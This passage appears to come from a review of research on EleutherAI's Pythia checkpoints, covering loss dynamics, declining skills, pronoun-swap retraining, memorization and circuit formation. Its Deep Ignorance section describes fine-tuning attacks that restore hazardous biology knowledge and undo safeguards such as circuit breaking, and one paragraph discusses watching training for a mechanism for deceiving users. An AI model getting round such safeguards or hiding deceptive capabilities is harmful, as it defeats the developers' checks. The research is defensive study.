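Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), Δᵢ is the size of the drop, λᵢ its steepness, and τᵢ the step at its midpoint, which the team calls the learning time. Many tokens had early learning times, and progressively fewer had later ones. The drops had similar shapes when aligned at their midpoints, so the average curve depended mainly on how many tokens the model was learning at each point in training.

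The team then gave more weight to training samples whose learning times came in the next stretch of training, and the validation loss fell 11 percent faster. This is better evidence than the curve fits alone, since fitting an S-shaped formula to almost any declining curve will produce one main drop. The training text is a company's own collection, so outsiders can't repeat the study exactly, but they could run the same analysis on Pythia's checkpoints.

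The result also bears on the supposed phase change in multiplication. Average accuracy over 500 prompts can rise gradually even if the model learns each product abruptly, because it can learn different products at different times. The 12B model's gradual improvement is therefore evidence against a single shared transition, but it doesn't rule out many small ones. Researchers have also looked for distinct stages in the models' internal structure, where averaging over questions is less of a problem.

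### Skills that get worse with training

More training doesn't improve every score. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested eight checkpoints of each of the eight original model sizes on 12 multiple-choice tasks. The 12B model got worse on eight of the tasks during training. On five of those, performance also fell faster in larger models.

In Memo Trap, one of the five, the model must end a famous quotation with a different last word. The prompt instructs it to end with "heavy" and then gives "Absence makes the heart grow". In another, the model must produce a sequence that alternates between A and B but ends unexpectedly. Two versions of TruthfulQA test whether the model gives more probability to true statements than to popular misconceptions, such as the idea that antibiotics cure a viral infection. In the fifth, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a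 bet was sensible in cases where a sensible bet lost or a foolish one won.

Memo Trap, the broken-pattern task and TruthfulQA all penalize a model for giving the continuation most likely in ordinary text. Pretraining rewards that continuation, so a model that has memorized more quotations will fail more often at changing them. As the models improved at predicting text, they became worse at following an instruction to depart from it.

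In another task, the model must copy a sentence without correcting the mistakes in it. Only the 12B model got worse at this task, though it had been among the best earlier in training. Michaelov and Bergen conclude that a good score at one checkpoint doesn't guarantee a good score later, and that developers should retest models after further training.

The researchers chose tasks already known to be harder for larger models, so the result of eight out of twelve can't be generalized to other tasks. Their regression treats the 64 combinations of size and checkpoint as independent, although the eight checkpoints of each model come from a single training run. The p-values are therefore too low, especially for weaker results such as Hindsight Neglect.

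### The late decline of the smallest models

In the smallest models, performance declines on ordinary text as well. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. Biderman and colleagues found that between step 93,000 and the end of training, accuracy on it fell from 21.4 to 18.5 percent for the standard 70M model and from 36.8 to 32.8 percent for the 160M model, while the 410M model improved from 50.0 to 51.6 percent. The standard models never repeat the Pile, so a second pass through the data can't be the cause.

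In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found that loss on a sample of the Pile itself rose late in training for models of up to 410M parameters. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the 160M model scored 79.6 percent at its best checkpoint and 73.4 percent at its last. They also used the larger models to predict how well the small ones would do. The final small models were on average 8 percent worse than predicted, and even their best checkpoints were about 4 percent worse.

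Godey and colleagues blame the last step of the computation. A model sums up the context in a vector h of d numbers, and the output table holds another vector w(v) for each token v. The probabilities are

p(v) = exp(w(v) · h) / Σ exp(w(u) · h)

where the sum runs over all tokens u. With some 50,000 tokens, the model needs 50,000 scores but has only d numbers to set them with. If d were 1, every score would be a fixed multiple of the same number, and the model could never raise two tokens with positive multiples except in a fixed proportion. A larger d loosens the constraint, but some combinations of probabilities remain out of reach, however good the earlier layers are. This is the softmax bottleneck. In Pythia, d is 512 for the 70M model, 768 for 160M, 1,024 for 410M and at least 2,048 for the rest.

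To find where the limit starts to matter, the team took trained models, froze everything except the output table, and trained new tables restricted to fewer effective dimensions. Predictions became noticeably worse below about 1,000 dimensions, regardless of model size. This is good evidence that a narrow output reduces accuracy.

The bottleneck doesn't explain why the loss goes up again. The model's width is the same at step 1,000 and step 143,000, so the bottleneck alone would produce a plateau. To explain the decline in performance, Godey and colleagues rely on changes that coincide with it. In the small models, the output table's main directions became steadily more equal in strength until a few suddenly dominated. In models of up to 160M parameters, the final context vectors also came to point in nearly the same direction. These changes could be causes or symptoms of the decline. The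 410M model also doesn't fit the account well, because its loss rises even though its width is just above the threshold and its final vectors don't bunch together. Retraining the 160M model with a less restrictive output layer would be a stronger test.

### The same text is not the same amount of training

The small models differ from the large ones in another way that could account for the decline. Their shared 300 billion tokens are an enormous amount for 70 million parameters and a modest one for 12 billion:

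300 billion / 70 million ≈ 4,300 tokens per parameter

300 billion / 12 billion = 25 tokens per parameter

A common rule of thumb is that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed compute budget. The table shows when each model reached that ratio.

| Model | Tokens per parameter at the end | Step at which it reached 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 4,284 | 668 |
| 160M | 1,874 | 1,526 |
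| 410M | 731 | 3,910 |
| 1B | 300 | 9,537 |
| 1.4B | 214 | 13,351 |
| 2.8B | 107 | 26,703 |
| 6.9B | 43 | 65,804 |
| 12B | 25 | 114,441 |

Comparing models of different sizes at the same step varies both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens per parameter. At step 65,000, the 6.9B model had trained on almost 20 tokens per parameter, while the 70M model was near 2,000. Such a comparison is useful for showing what a larger model learns from the same text, but it can't show how models differ when each has trained equally long for its size.

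The two explanations for the late decline predict it in almost exactly the same models. The models that decline are the narrow ones, which are also the ones trained on more than 700 tokens per parameter. EleutherAI would have had to train the 12B model on nearly 9 trillion tokens to match the 410M model's tokens per parameter. Pythia doesn't show whether the 12B model would also have declined with that much training.

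The number of training tokens per parameter also affects the shape of the loss curve. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, trained models from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters and divided each loss curve by its final value. At 20 tokens per parameter, the curves for models of different sizes nearly coincided. With more tokens per parameter, the loss dropped earlier in the run and then stayed flatter for longer. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) had already reported such matching curves in smaller experiments.

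The match required two other things to be equal: the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer's timescale, roughly the share of training over which the weights average past updates. The formula for the timescale is

τ = B / (η · λ · D)

with B the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the total number of tokens. All Pythia models share B, λ and D, but the 70M model's peak learning rate is about eight times the 12B model's, so the 12B model's timescale is about eight times as long. Two of the three conditions vary across the suite, so a difference in the timing of a skill between two sizes may partly reflect the training recipe.

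Choosing checkpoints with equal ratios of tokens to parameters doesn't solve this. At step 1,000, the 70M model has trained on 30 tokens per parameter, close to the finished 12B model's 25. But its learning rate was still rising at that step, whereas the 12B model's had fallen to a tenth of its peak. A fair comparison needs new runs, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. Bergsma and colleagues built such a family, Celerity, with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters and sets of models trained at 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter.

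### What improves with size

Even with the training recipe under control, a lower loss doesn't reveal what a larger model does better. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained models of 14 to 472 million parameters and found that progress slows abruptly after about 5,000 steps. From then on the loss at step T is close to

L(T) = L_d · (t_d / T)^r

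where t_d is the step of the slowdown, L_d the loss at that point and r the rate of later progress. For the 14M model L_d was 4.05 and r was 0.013, so doubling the length of training lowers the loss by only 0.9 percent. For OLMo 7B, which the team also analysed, they were 2.64 and 0.053, and a doubling gains 3.6 percent.

Mircea and colleagues traced the slowdown to conflicts between tokens. As it set in, updates that improved the predictions of some tokens increasingly worsened those of others, a pattern they call zero-sum learning. The share of the individual changes that cancelled out rose from about 50 to 95 percent, which cuts net progress tenfold, while the changes shrank by only a third. This is another possible reason why small models stall, though the paper explains why progress slows, not why the loss rises again.

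Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* that only one part of the loss, error-entropy, improves reliably with model size. They rank all tokens by probability and record the rank of the correct one. Error-entropy measures how widely those ranks are spread, so it is low when the correct token is nearly always at or near the top. The other two parts depend on how much probability the model assigns at each rank.

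Results from the Pythia models only partly support this claim. On Wikipedia text, a power law in model size explained 97.7 percent of the variation in error-entropy and 94.5 percent of the variation in the ordinary loss. On C4 web text, it fitted the ordinary loss better, explaining 99.3 percent of the variation compared with 98.3 percent for error-entropy. The confidence term, one of the parts that supposedly don't scale, also followed a power law fairly well on both datasets, at 81 and 84 percent. Because there are so few model sizes, and tokens per parameter fall as size rises, small differences in fit can't show which quantity is fundamental.

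### Why a count is not a cause

Checkpoints can show that accuracy rises with term frequency, but common terms also differ from rare ones in other ways. The most frequent numbers below 100 are probably small or round ones, such as 1, 2 and 10, which are also the easiest to multiply by. Accuracy would then be higher for common operands even if the model learned one general method and frequency had no effect on it.

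Trivia questions have the same problem. A well-known person turns up in many kinds of text, so a model can learn the answer from passages the count leaves out. Famous names are also better guesses, because a model that answers "London" whenever it is asked for a British city will often be right.

The effect of a number's frequency is also hard to separate from the effect of further training. EleutherAI shuffled the text, so a number occurs about ten times as often in the first 130,000 steps as in the first 13,000, and its count rises alongside everything else the model learns. A researcher can partly separate the two effects by comparing different terms at different checkpoints, for instance a common name early in training with a name a tenth as common that reaches the same count later. If the model does better on the rarer name at the later checkpoint, general progress probably contributed,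 though the two names may also differ in difficulty.

Biderman and colleagues suggest counting how often a fact occurs in the training text to estimate whether a model of a given size will recall it. A reliable association is enough for that estimate, but it doesn't show that adding a hundred more mentions of a fact would teach it to the model. To test that, someone has to change the text and train the model again.

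## Retraining from a checkpoint on altered text

Training a whole model again on altered text is expensive, but Pythia's checkpoints let a researcher repeat only part of a run. The researcher loads the weights and optimizer state from step s and continues with the original batches, changing one thing in them. If b(t) is the original batch at step t and b′(t) the altered one, the two branches are

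original: θ(t + 1) = θ(t) + u(θ(t), b(t))

altered: θ′(t + 1) = θ′(t) + u(θ′(t), b′(t)), with θ′(s) = θ(s)

Here u is the update that the optimizer makes. The branches share their starting weights, learning-rate schedule, batch order and all unaltered text, so only the alteration can make them diverge, apart from rounding differences. A third branch, resumed from the same checkpoint on unaltered text, would show how much rounding alone makes two runs diverge. In the README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, EleutherAI lists causal interventions of this kind as a benefit of training every model on the same data in the same order.

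Comparing two models trained on different text collections would be much less informative, because the collections would differ in subject, style and quality as well as in the feature of interest. Biderman and colleagues add that even the order of the data may affect how biased a model becomes.

### Replacing "he" with "she"

The Pythia paper used this method to study gender bias. Biderman and colleagues resumed training the deduplicated 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models from 21 billion tokens before the end, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. This covered the last 7 percent of the run, or about 10,000 steps. For the 1.4B model, they also resumed from 63 billion tokens before the end, covering the last 21 percent, or about 30,000 steps.

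The processor time of the original runs gives an estimate of the cost:

| Model | Share of training repeated | Approximate A100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 7% | 36 |
| 410M | 7% | 178 |
| 1.4B | 7% | 498 |
| 1.4B | 21% | 1,495 |
| 6.9B | 7% | 2,345 |

All five runs together take about 4,550 processor-hours, less than a seventh of the processor time needed to train one 6.9B model from the start. The 6.9B retraining run would take about 18 hours on the 128 processors that EleutherAI used for the original model.

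The team measured bias with two benchmarks, neither of them designed for models that continue text. WinoBias tests how a program links pronouns to occupations. In one prompt, a mover greets a librarian and asks the librarian where the books were, and the model has to predict whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". Nothing in the prompt reveals the librarian's gender, so the model can only go by the occupation. The team used only the sentences whose original pronoun fitted the stereotype, and counted how often the model gave that pronoun the higher probability. A score of 1 means the model always follows the stereotype, and 0.5 means no bias.

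CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype more strongly than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, so 50 percent means no preference. The team used the English sentences about gender from a version that other researchers had revised after criticism of the original.

On WinoBias, the stereotype score fell in every retrained model. The 6.9B model changed most, from favouring stereotyped answers when retraining began to favouring anti-stereotyped ones later. On CrowS-Pairs, the score also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started with more bias. The CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated a lot between checkpoints, and the team could not tell whether the models' bias was changing or the benchmark was unreliable.

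The team checked for damage to the models' general ability with LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, and found no large drop in accuracy. But the most likely damage is that a model trained on billions of tokens in which men such as Napoleon are called "she" may have become worse at referring to men, and LAMBADA would seldom reveal this. In its model card for the retrained 1.4B model, EleutherAI advises against using it for anything except research on how pronouns influence language models.

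### Why the 6.9B model's reversal is puzzling

The simplest explanation for the lower WinoBias scores is that the retrained models say "her" more often, whatever the occupation. That would explain a fall towards 0.5 but not a fall below it. In this invented example, half the questions are about stereotypically female occupations and half about stereotypically male ones:

| Model | Says "her" for female-stereotyped jobs | Says "him" for male-stereotyped jobs | Score |
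|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 70% | 80% | 0.75 |
| Always says "her" | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Anti-stereotyped | 40% | 40% | 0.40 |

A model can score below 0.5 on a balanced set only by saying "him" more often for librarians than for movers. The altered text had hardly any masculine pronouns, so the model could not have learned this directly from it. An unbalanced set would allow a simpler explanation. If 55 percent of the questions were about male-stereotyped occupations, a model that always said "her" would score 0.45. Biderman and colleagues report only the combined score, and separate figures for the two kinds of occupation would show which explanation is right. Anyone can compute them because the retrained weights are public, for example on the page for EleutherAI's *pythia-intervention-6.9b-deduped*.

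A general shift towards feminine pronouns would also affect the CrowS-Pairs score, lowering it on pairs whose more stereotyped sentence is about a man and raising it on pairs where that sentence is about a woman. The overall change therefore depends partly on how many pairs of each kind the benchmark contains.

The team's explanations for the effect of size are also hard to reconcile. On WinoBias, they suggest that larger models show less stereotyped bias because they can learn more complex relations between occupations and pronouns. On CrowS-Pairs, they suggest that larger models learn bias more robustly because they are better at modelling correlations in the text. If greater capacity can explain both results, it can't predict whether a larger model will be more or less biased. In another test of the finished models, fairness scores showed no steady trend with size. *Are Models Biased on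 Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) reports scores of 18.3 for the 70M model, 15.1 for 410M, 25.8 for 1.4B, 20.6 for 6.9B and 28.5 for 12B on one set of 4,404 sentence pairs.

### Changing a bias and forming one

The experiment is good evidence that changing pronouns late in training changes which pronouns the models prefer, but much weaker evidence about how the bias arose. Both interventions begin during the deduplicated models' second pass through the text, at about steps 113,000 and 133,000, so the models had already trained on the unaltered version of every document whose pronouns the team changed. The team therefore tested whether new text could override associations the models already had.

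The new text also could not change the weights as much, because the learning rate had fallen to about 11 percent of its peak by step 133,000. The last 7 percent of steps account for only about 1.3 percent of the learning rate summed over the whole run, and the last 21 percent for about 5 percent. Even these small updates shifted the scores. A 6.9B model can evidently keep adjusting its use of pronouns until very late in training, which argues against the idea that early text fixes a bias permanently. But this result doesn't show how strongly the same change would act at step 5,000, when the learning rate is near its peak and the model has fewer associations to overwrite.

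The team removed nearly all the masculine pronouns rather than balancing them with feminine ones, so the result doesn't show what a model would learn from balanced text. It also can't show whether models exaggerate the biases in their training text, a known problem that the team gives as a reason for the study. Testing that would require retraining on several versions of the text, with masculine pronouns making up, say, 25, 50 and 75 percent of the total, and comparing the models' preferences with those shares.

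Each condition had a single run, so a difference between the 7 and 21 percent interventions, or between neighbouring model sizes, could come partly from chance. Repeating the 7 percent intervention on the 1.4B model five times, with five control runs on unaltered text, would take about 5,000 A100-hours. Training a 1.4B model on altered text from its first step would take 7,120 A100-hours and would directly test how the bias forms.

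The later study *Rewriting History* (2025) addresses some of these objections with a different model family. At intermediate stages of pretraining, it swapped the gender of pronouns only in documents that mention stereotyped occupations. It measured the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that contradict it. That difference shrank in both model sizes tested, for both male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped occupations, and shrank most in the 1B model, which had more bias to begin with. Because the study changed only the relevant documents, a general drift towards "she" is a less likely explanation. The study supports the main finding of the Pythia experiment, though it also starts from a partly trained model.

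### Bias from checkpoint to checkpoint

Pythia's checkpoints let researchers watch a bias develop without retraining anything, but few have done so. The most direct study is *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, a short paper from Apple (Patel, Sivakumar et al., 2025), which applied WinoBias to checkpoints of the 6.9B and 160M models. It used sentences in which the grammar makes clear which of two workers the pronoun refers to. The model answered one question about that worker's gender and another about the second worker's gender, which the sentence doesn't give. It could answer "male", "female" or "not specified".

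The team wanted a measure that takes account of confidence, because a model that gives "male" a probability of 0.95 is more biased than one that gives it 0.34. If p is the probability of the correct answer among the three options, its score on one prompt is

½ · [log(1/m) + p · log(p/m)], where m = (1 + p)/2

The score is 0 when p is 1 and rises as p falls. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.06 for p = 0.5 and 0.31 for p = 0.1. The team averaged the scores over the prompts whose correct answer was "male", did the same for "female", and used the difference between the two averages as a measure of unfairness.

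In the 6.9B model, the two averages stayed close until about step 80,000 and then separated, as the model became better and more confident at answering "male". Patel and colleagues calculate that stopping at step 80,000 would have reduced the difference by 92.5 percent, from 0.73 to 0.05, and lowered LAMBADA accuracy by 1.7 percent. The 0.73 can't be right as reported, because no score in the formula can exceed 0.5. The values may be on another scale, in which case the percentage would still hold. The team also found that when the sentence gave no gender, the 6.9B model was more likely than the 160M model to assume one, usually male.

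A gap that opens after step 80,000 would matter for the pronoun experiment because the retraining would have interrupted a bias that was still growing. The evidence for that timing is thin. The team repeated each test five times with the options in a different order, so its significance tests account for the wording of the prompt, but they can't account for chance in training because there is only one 6.9B run. The small difference at step 80,000 could also mean that the model was equally bad at both answers, which wouldn't make it fair in any useful sense. Patel and colleagues say that early stopping works around bias instead of removing it, and might worsen other biases.

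They also computed the stereotype score from the Pythia paper. It fell slightly during training, which they interpret as a slight increase in bias. That makes sense only if the score was below 0.5, meaning the 6.9B model already leaned against the stereotype. In the Pythia paper, the 6.9B model leaned towards the stereotype before the pronoun change. The two teams asked their questions differently, which may be enough to reverse the direction of the measured bias. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models prefer "they" more and "he" less when a prompt makes it obvious that gender is being tested. Comparing a model with its retrained version on the same prompt is safer than interpreting either score alone.

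Earlier work on other models suggests what a fuller study could look like. *The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022) studied a small model of an older design, trained on Wikipedia, whose weights the team could follow at every step. The model's representation of gender went through distinct phases and became concentrated in the input embeddings, and correcting those embeddings could reduce bias in a later task. Oskar van der Wal later helped with the Pythia experiment. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) found no steady build-up of gender bias in BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in missing words.

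Recent studies of newer models mostly begin where pretraining ends. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) compared four stages of OLMo-3-7B. What it calls deep bias was 9.8 percent after pretraining and 12.6 percent after all later training, while what it calls shallow bias rose from 8.0 to 38.9 percent. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that post-training hardly changes where bias is located inside an OLMo 3 model. Its researchers wanted to examine pretraining too, but say that the latest instruction-tuned models don't come with public pretraining snapshots. If much of the lasting bias does form in pretraining, Pythia is currently one of the few model suites in which researchers can study how, and most of that work hasn't been done.

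### Inserting passages to see what sticks

Retraining can also settle questions about memorization that counting can't. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) resumed training from Pythia checkpoints in two branches, one on the original text and one with new passages inserted. The passages were 100 extracts of 256 tokens each from web pages published after the Pile was compiled, so the models could not have already trained on them. The team also made a version of each passage with its tokens in random order.

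Because EleutherAI doesn't offer optimizer states for intermediate steps, Huang and colleagues rebuilt them for most experiments. They started from an earlier checkpoint with an empty optimizer, trained on about a million of the original sequences, and kept the optimizer's resulting running averages. To measure memorization, they prompted the model with extracts of 8 to 64 tokens from a passage and recorded the longest stretch it continued correctly. This measure is more lenient than the 32-extractable test, which uses a single prompt.

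To test single exposure, the researchers put a passage into one batch at step 80,000 of the 2.8B and 6.9B models and trained for another 200 steps. Recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, probably because Adam's running average of gradients keeps pushing the weights in the same direction for a while. With 128 sequences in a batch, the 6.9B model's peak recall was about 12 tokens for ordinary passages and about 5 for shuffled ones. Recall of ordinary passages got shorter as the batches got larger, and Pythia's own batches had 1,024 sequences. The researchers conclude that models up to this size are extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage from one exposure.

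The single-exposure test started with an empty optimizer, which makes this conclusion stronger. Adam's first update from empty averages moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, much more than a typical update, so the passage inserted in that first batch had an unusually good chance of being memorized. However, the team averaged over only 16 passages. Even if none of the 16 had reached 32 tokens, the true rate could still be as high as 17 percent, and memorized sequences are rare in Pythia anyway.

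The team therefore also looked for apparent cases in the original training text. Among sequences that the 6.9B model had memorized, 94 percent occurred at least once in every 5 million training sequences, which means about 29 times or more over the whole run. Huang and colleagues read through the other 6 percent and sorted them by hand:

| Type of rare memorized sequence | Share |
|---|---|
| Template whose variable parts were mostly in the prompt | 54% |
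| Variant of common text, with different spacing, punctuation or wording | 21% |
| Number series or repeating pattern | 17% |
| Combination of common phrases that the prompt specifies | 8% |

In some cases, a checkpoint saved before the sequence appeared in training could already produce it. This supports Prashanth and colleagues' suspicion that much of their recollected class consists of slight variants of common text.

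### Do later checkpoints memorize more?

To compare stages of training, Huang and colleagues inserted passages into the training data of the 160M and 2.8B models at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000, with one copy in every 50,000 or 10,000 sequences. They measured recall after 40 copies for the 160M model and after 20 for the 2.8B model. Even at the lower rate, a full Pythia run would contain nearly 3,000 copies, so these passages were as frequent as a common software licence and much more frequent than a private email.

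Later checkpoints memorized longer stretches, and the larger model memorized more from half as many copies. The Poisson test in the Pythia paper found instead that position in training hardly affects memorization, but it measured something different. Huang and colleagues tested recall straight after a burst of copies, whereas the Poisson test examined the finished model, and most of the text that model had memorized was repeated throughout the whole run. If a model needs dozens of copies to memorize a passage, the position of any one of them should matter little. The insertion results don't show how much the models would still recall after another 50,000 steps.

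The conflict with Lesci and colleagues is sharper. They found that training on a text has a stronger immediate effect early in the run. But they measured the gain in log-probability, and a model can gain less from a passage yet recite more of it. Suppose reciting a passage requires an average loss of 0.2 per token. An early checkpoint that starts at 5 must gain 4.8, while a later one that starts at 3 must gain only 2.8. The later checkpoint could recite the passage after fewer copies even if it gained a third less from each one.

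That can't be the full explanation, because later checkpoints also memorized more of the shuffled passages, which contain little that a model could predict. Huang and colleagues suggest that models gradually acquire a general ability to store arbitrary strings, perhaps from seeing web addresses and identifiers in the training text. Shuffled passages were still harder to memorize than ordinary ones in every case except the 2.8B model at step 10,000.

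The advice that developers put sensitive text early in training still looks sound, with the addition that they avoid repeated text near the end. Removing a passage after training is difficult. When the team replaced parts of a model's internal state while it was reciting a passage, many of the tokens did not change, which suggests that the model was producing them by ordinary prediction. Methods for making a model forget a passage often left the passage recoverable and made the model worse in general.

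### Leaving the text out from the start

If removing text from a model after training works badly, the alternative is to keep it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with text about biology that could help someone build a weapon. The team came from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Stella Biderman, who had the idea, and Kyle O'Brien had both worked on Pythia.

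The models have the architecture of Pythia 6.9B, but the experiment is a cousin of the pronoun study, not a continuation of it:

| | Pronoun experiment | *Deep Ignorance* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Late Pythia checkpoint | Random weights |
| Text | Deduplicated Pile | DCLM, a newer web collection, plus a final mix of selected text |
| Training on altered text | 21 or 63 billion tokens | 550 billion tokens |
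| Alteration | Masculine pronouns become feminine | Documents with certain biology terms removed |
| Otherwise identical batches | Yes | No |

Starting from random weights removes the main weakness of the pronoun study, since the filtered models never train on the unaltered text. But at the speed of the original 6.9B run, training on 550 billion tokens would take about 61,000 A100-hours per model, 26 times as many as the largest pronoun run. The comparison is also less exact, because removing documents changes what is in each batch and the filtered models had to repeat a little text to reach the same number of tokens. These changes are unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one the team found, but small side effects would be hard to attribute.

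The filter has up to two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two technical terms from a list that a language model extracted from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. It flagged 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. The strong filter removes every flagged document. The weak filter uses a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens, and keeps about half of them. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training. The team preferred to remove too much, so the experiment measures the effect of removing a broad range of biology text, including harmless material.

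O'Brien and colleagues tested with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, and they trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50 percent. They therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model is not shown the options and the program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer.

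On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text. The team saw no loss of ability in other subjects.

More importantly, the knowledge was hard to restore in the filtered models. Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on text of their choice, and earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores. This fits the idea that circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the weights, while filtering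 keeps the model from learning it.

The test favours the filter somewhat, because the list of terms and the attack text came from the same papers, and the benchmark covers the same subjects. The error bars come from repeated attacks, not from repeated training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot for a determined attacker. They think good training data would be harder to get, and note that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make.

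The filtered models could still use information in the prompt, and they answered well when it included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with such a passage. An attempt to go further than filtering by training models on false biology also failed, and often raised their scores.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data suits precise knowledge, which a model can get from only a few documents, but not general tendencies such as toxicity, which it can pick up almost anywhere. When Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues removed toxic or harmful text from training data, some of their models became easier to manipulate. Gender bias is also a general tendency, and the pronoun experiment shows that altered text can shift it. However, Biderman and colleagues did not then fine-tune their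 retrained models on ordinary text, so how quickly the old preferences would return is unknown.

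## Looking for circuits and stages inside the checkpoints

Retraining experiments link a change in the text to a change in behaviour, but they don't show what happened inside the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain this by working out which computations a network performs. They usually study circuits, which are small sets of attention heads and feedforward parts that together perform an identifiable computation. Most circuit research examines finished models, while developmental interpretability follows internal structure through training, often looking for distinct stages.

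Stages matter to safety researchers because they affect when a developer should test a model. If a mechanism for deceiving users formed within a short stretch of training and left a clear internal signal, the developer could watch for the signal, test the checkpoints around it and adjust the training. If the mechanism formed gradually, no single checkpoint would stand out, and the developer would have to keep testing throughout training. A signal would be most useful if it appeared before the model's output changed. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) argue in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that monitoring new capabilities requires measurements that signal when and where a mechanism forms. Pythia's models have few abilities that raise safety concerns, so researchers have looked for these signals in simple skills such as grammar and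 bracket matching.

### Induction heads

The best-known internal change in language models during training is the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the same text. For example, if an article mentions a Dr Velquist and the tokenizer splits the name into "Vel" and "quist", an induction head can help the model predict "quist" when "Vel" appears again, even if the name never occurred in the training text.

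In the simplest version, two heads in different layers produce this prediction. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "quist" holds the information that "Vel" came before it. At the second "Vel", the induction head in the later layer attends mostly to that position and raises the probability of "quist". The same two heads work for any pair of tokens, so they provide a basic form of in-context learning.

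In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described how induction heads formed in the company's own models. The heads formed fairly suddenly, and the models became better at using earlier text at about the same time. According to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), this happened after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens in models of every size. In Pythia, that range corresponds to steps 950 to 2,400, or about the first 1 to 2 percent of training.

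### Circuits for four simple tasks

Tigges and colleagues wanted to know whether a circuit found in a finished model would also describe the same model earlier in training, or a model of another size. They chose four tasks that small models can learn and that other researchers had already studied:

| Task | Example prompt | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary", not "John" |
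| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he", not "she" |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | A number above 32 |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are", not "is" |

They tested behaviour in models from 70M to 12B and searched for circuits in those up to 2.8B, at every checkpoint. The search treats the model as a network of connections between its attention heads and feedforward layers. Each prompt is paired with a corrupted version that has a different answer, such as a prompt in which Mary gives the drink. For every connection, the method uses gradients to estimate how much performance would change if the connection carried its value from the corrupted prompt. It then looks for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that keeps at least 80 percent of the model's performance when everything outside the set comes from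 the corrupted prompt. The search considered at most 5 percent of a model's connections.

Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training in most of the models, and the greater-than skill followed immediately. Successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", formed at around the same time. The key components for the indirect-object task are name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output. These heads formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance.

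Tigges and colleagues conclude that these heads are responsible for the new skills. Removing the heads lowers performance, which supports this conclusion, but the agreement in timing may be partly a result of the method. A head counts only if it belongs to the circuit, and the search finds no meaningful circuit until the model can do the task. The curve would therefore omit an induction head that formed earlier but had no role in the task yet.

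After the skills appeared, the attention heads that performed them kept changing. In the 160M model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Late in training, the main successor head lost its function just as another head took it up. Performance hardly changed as heads gained and lost these roles.

The team then checked whether the method of solving the task had changed along with the heads. In the finished 160M model, the indirect-object circuit works in three steps:

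1. Induction heads register that one name has occurred twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name-mover heads away from the repeated name.
3. The name-mover heads copy the other name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated one.

For each step, the team measured how much of the possible effect ran through the expected heads. The shares were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the last step, at every checkpoint tested after the circuit had formed. The same held for the larger models up to 2.8B, though these also used heads that detect duplicate tokens directly. So the steps of the computation stayed the same when individual heads changed roles, at least for this task. A list of the heads in a dangerous circuit might therefore become outdated after further training, while a description of the computation might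 still hold.

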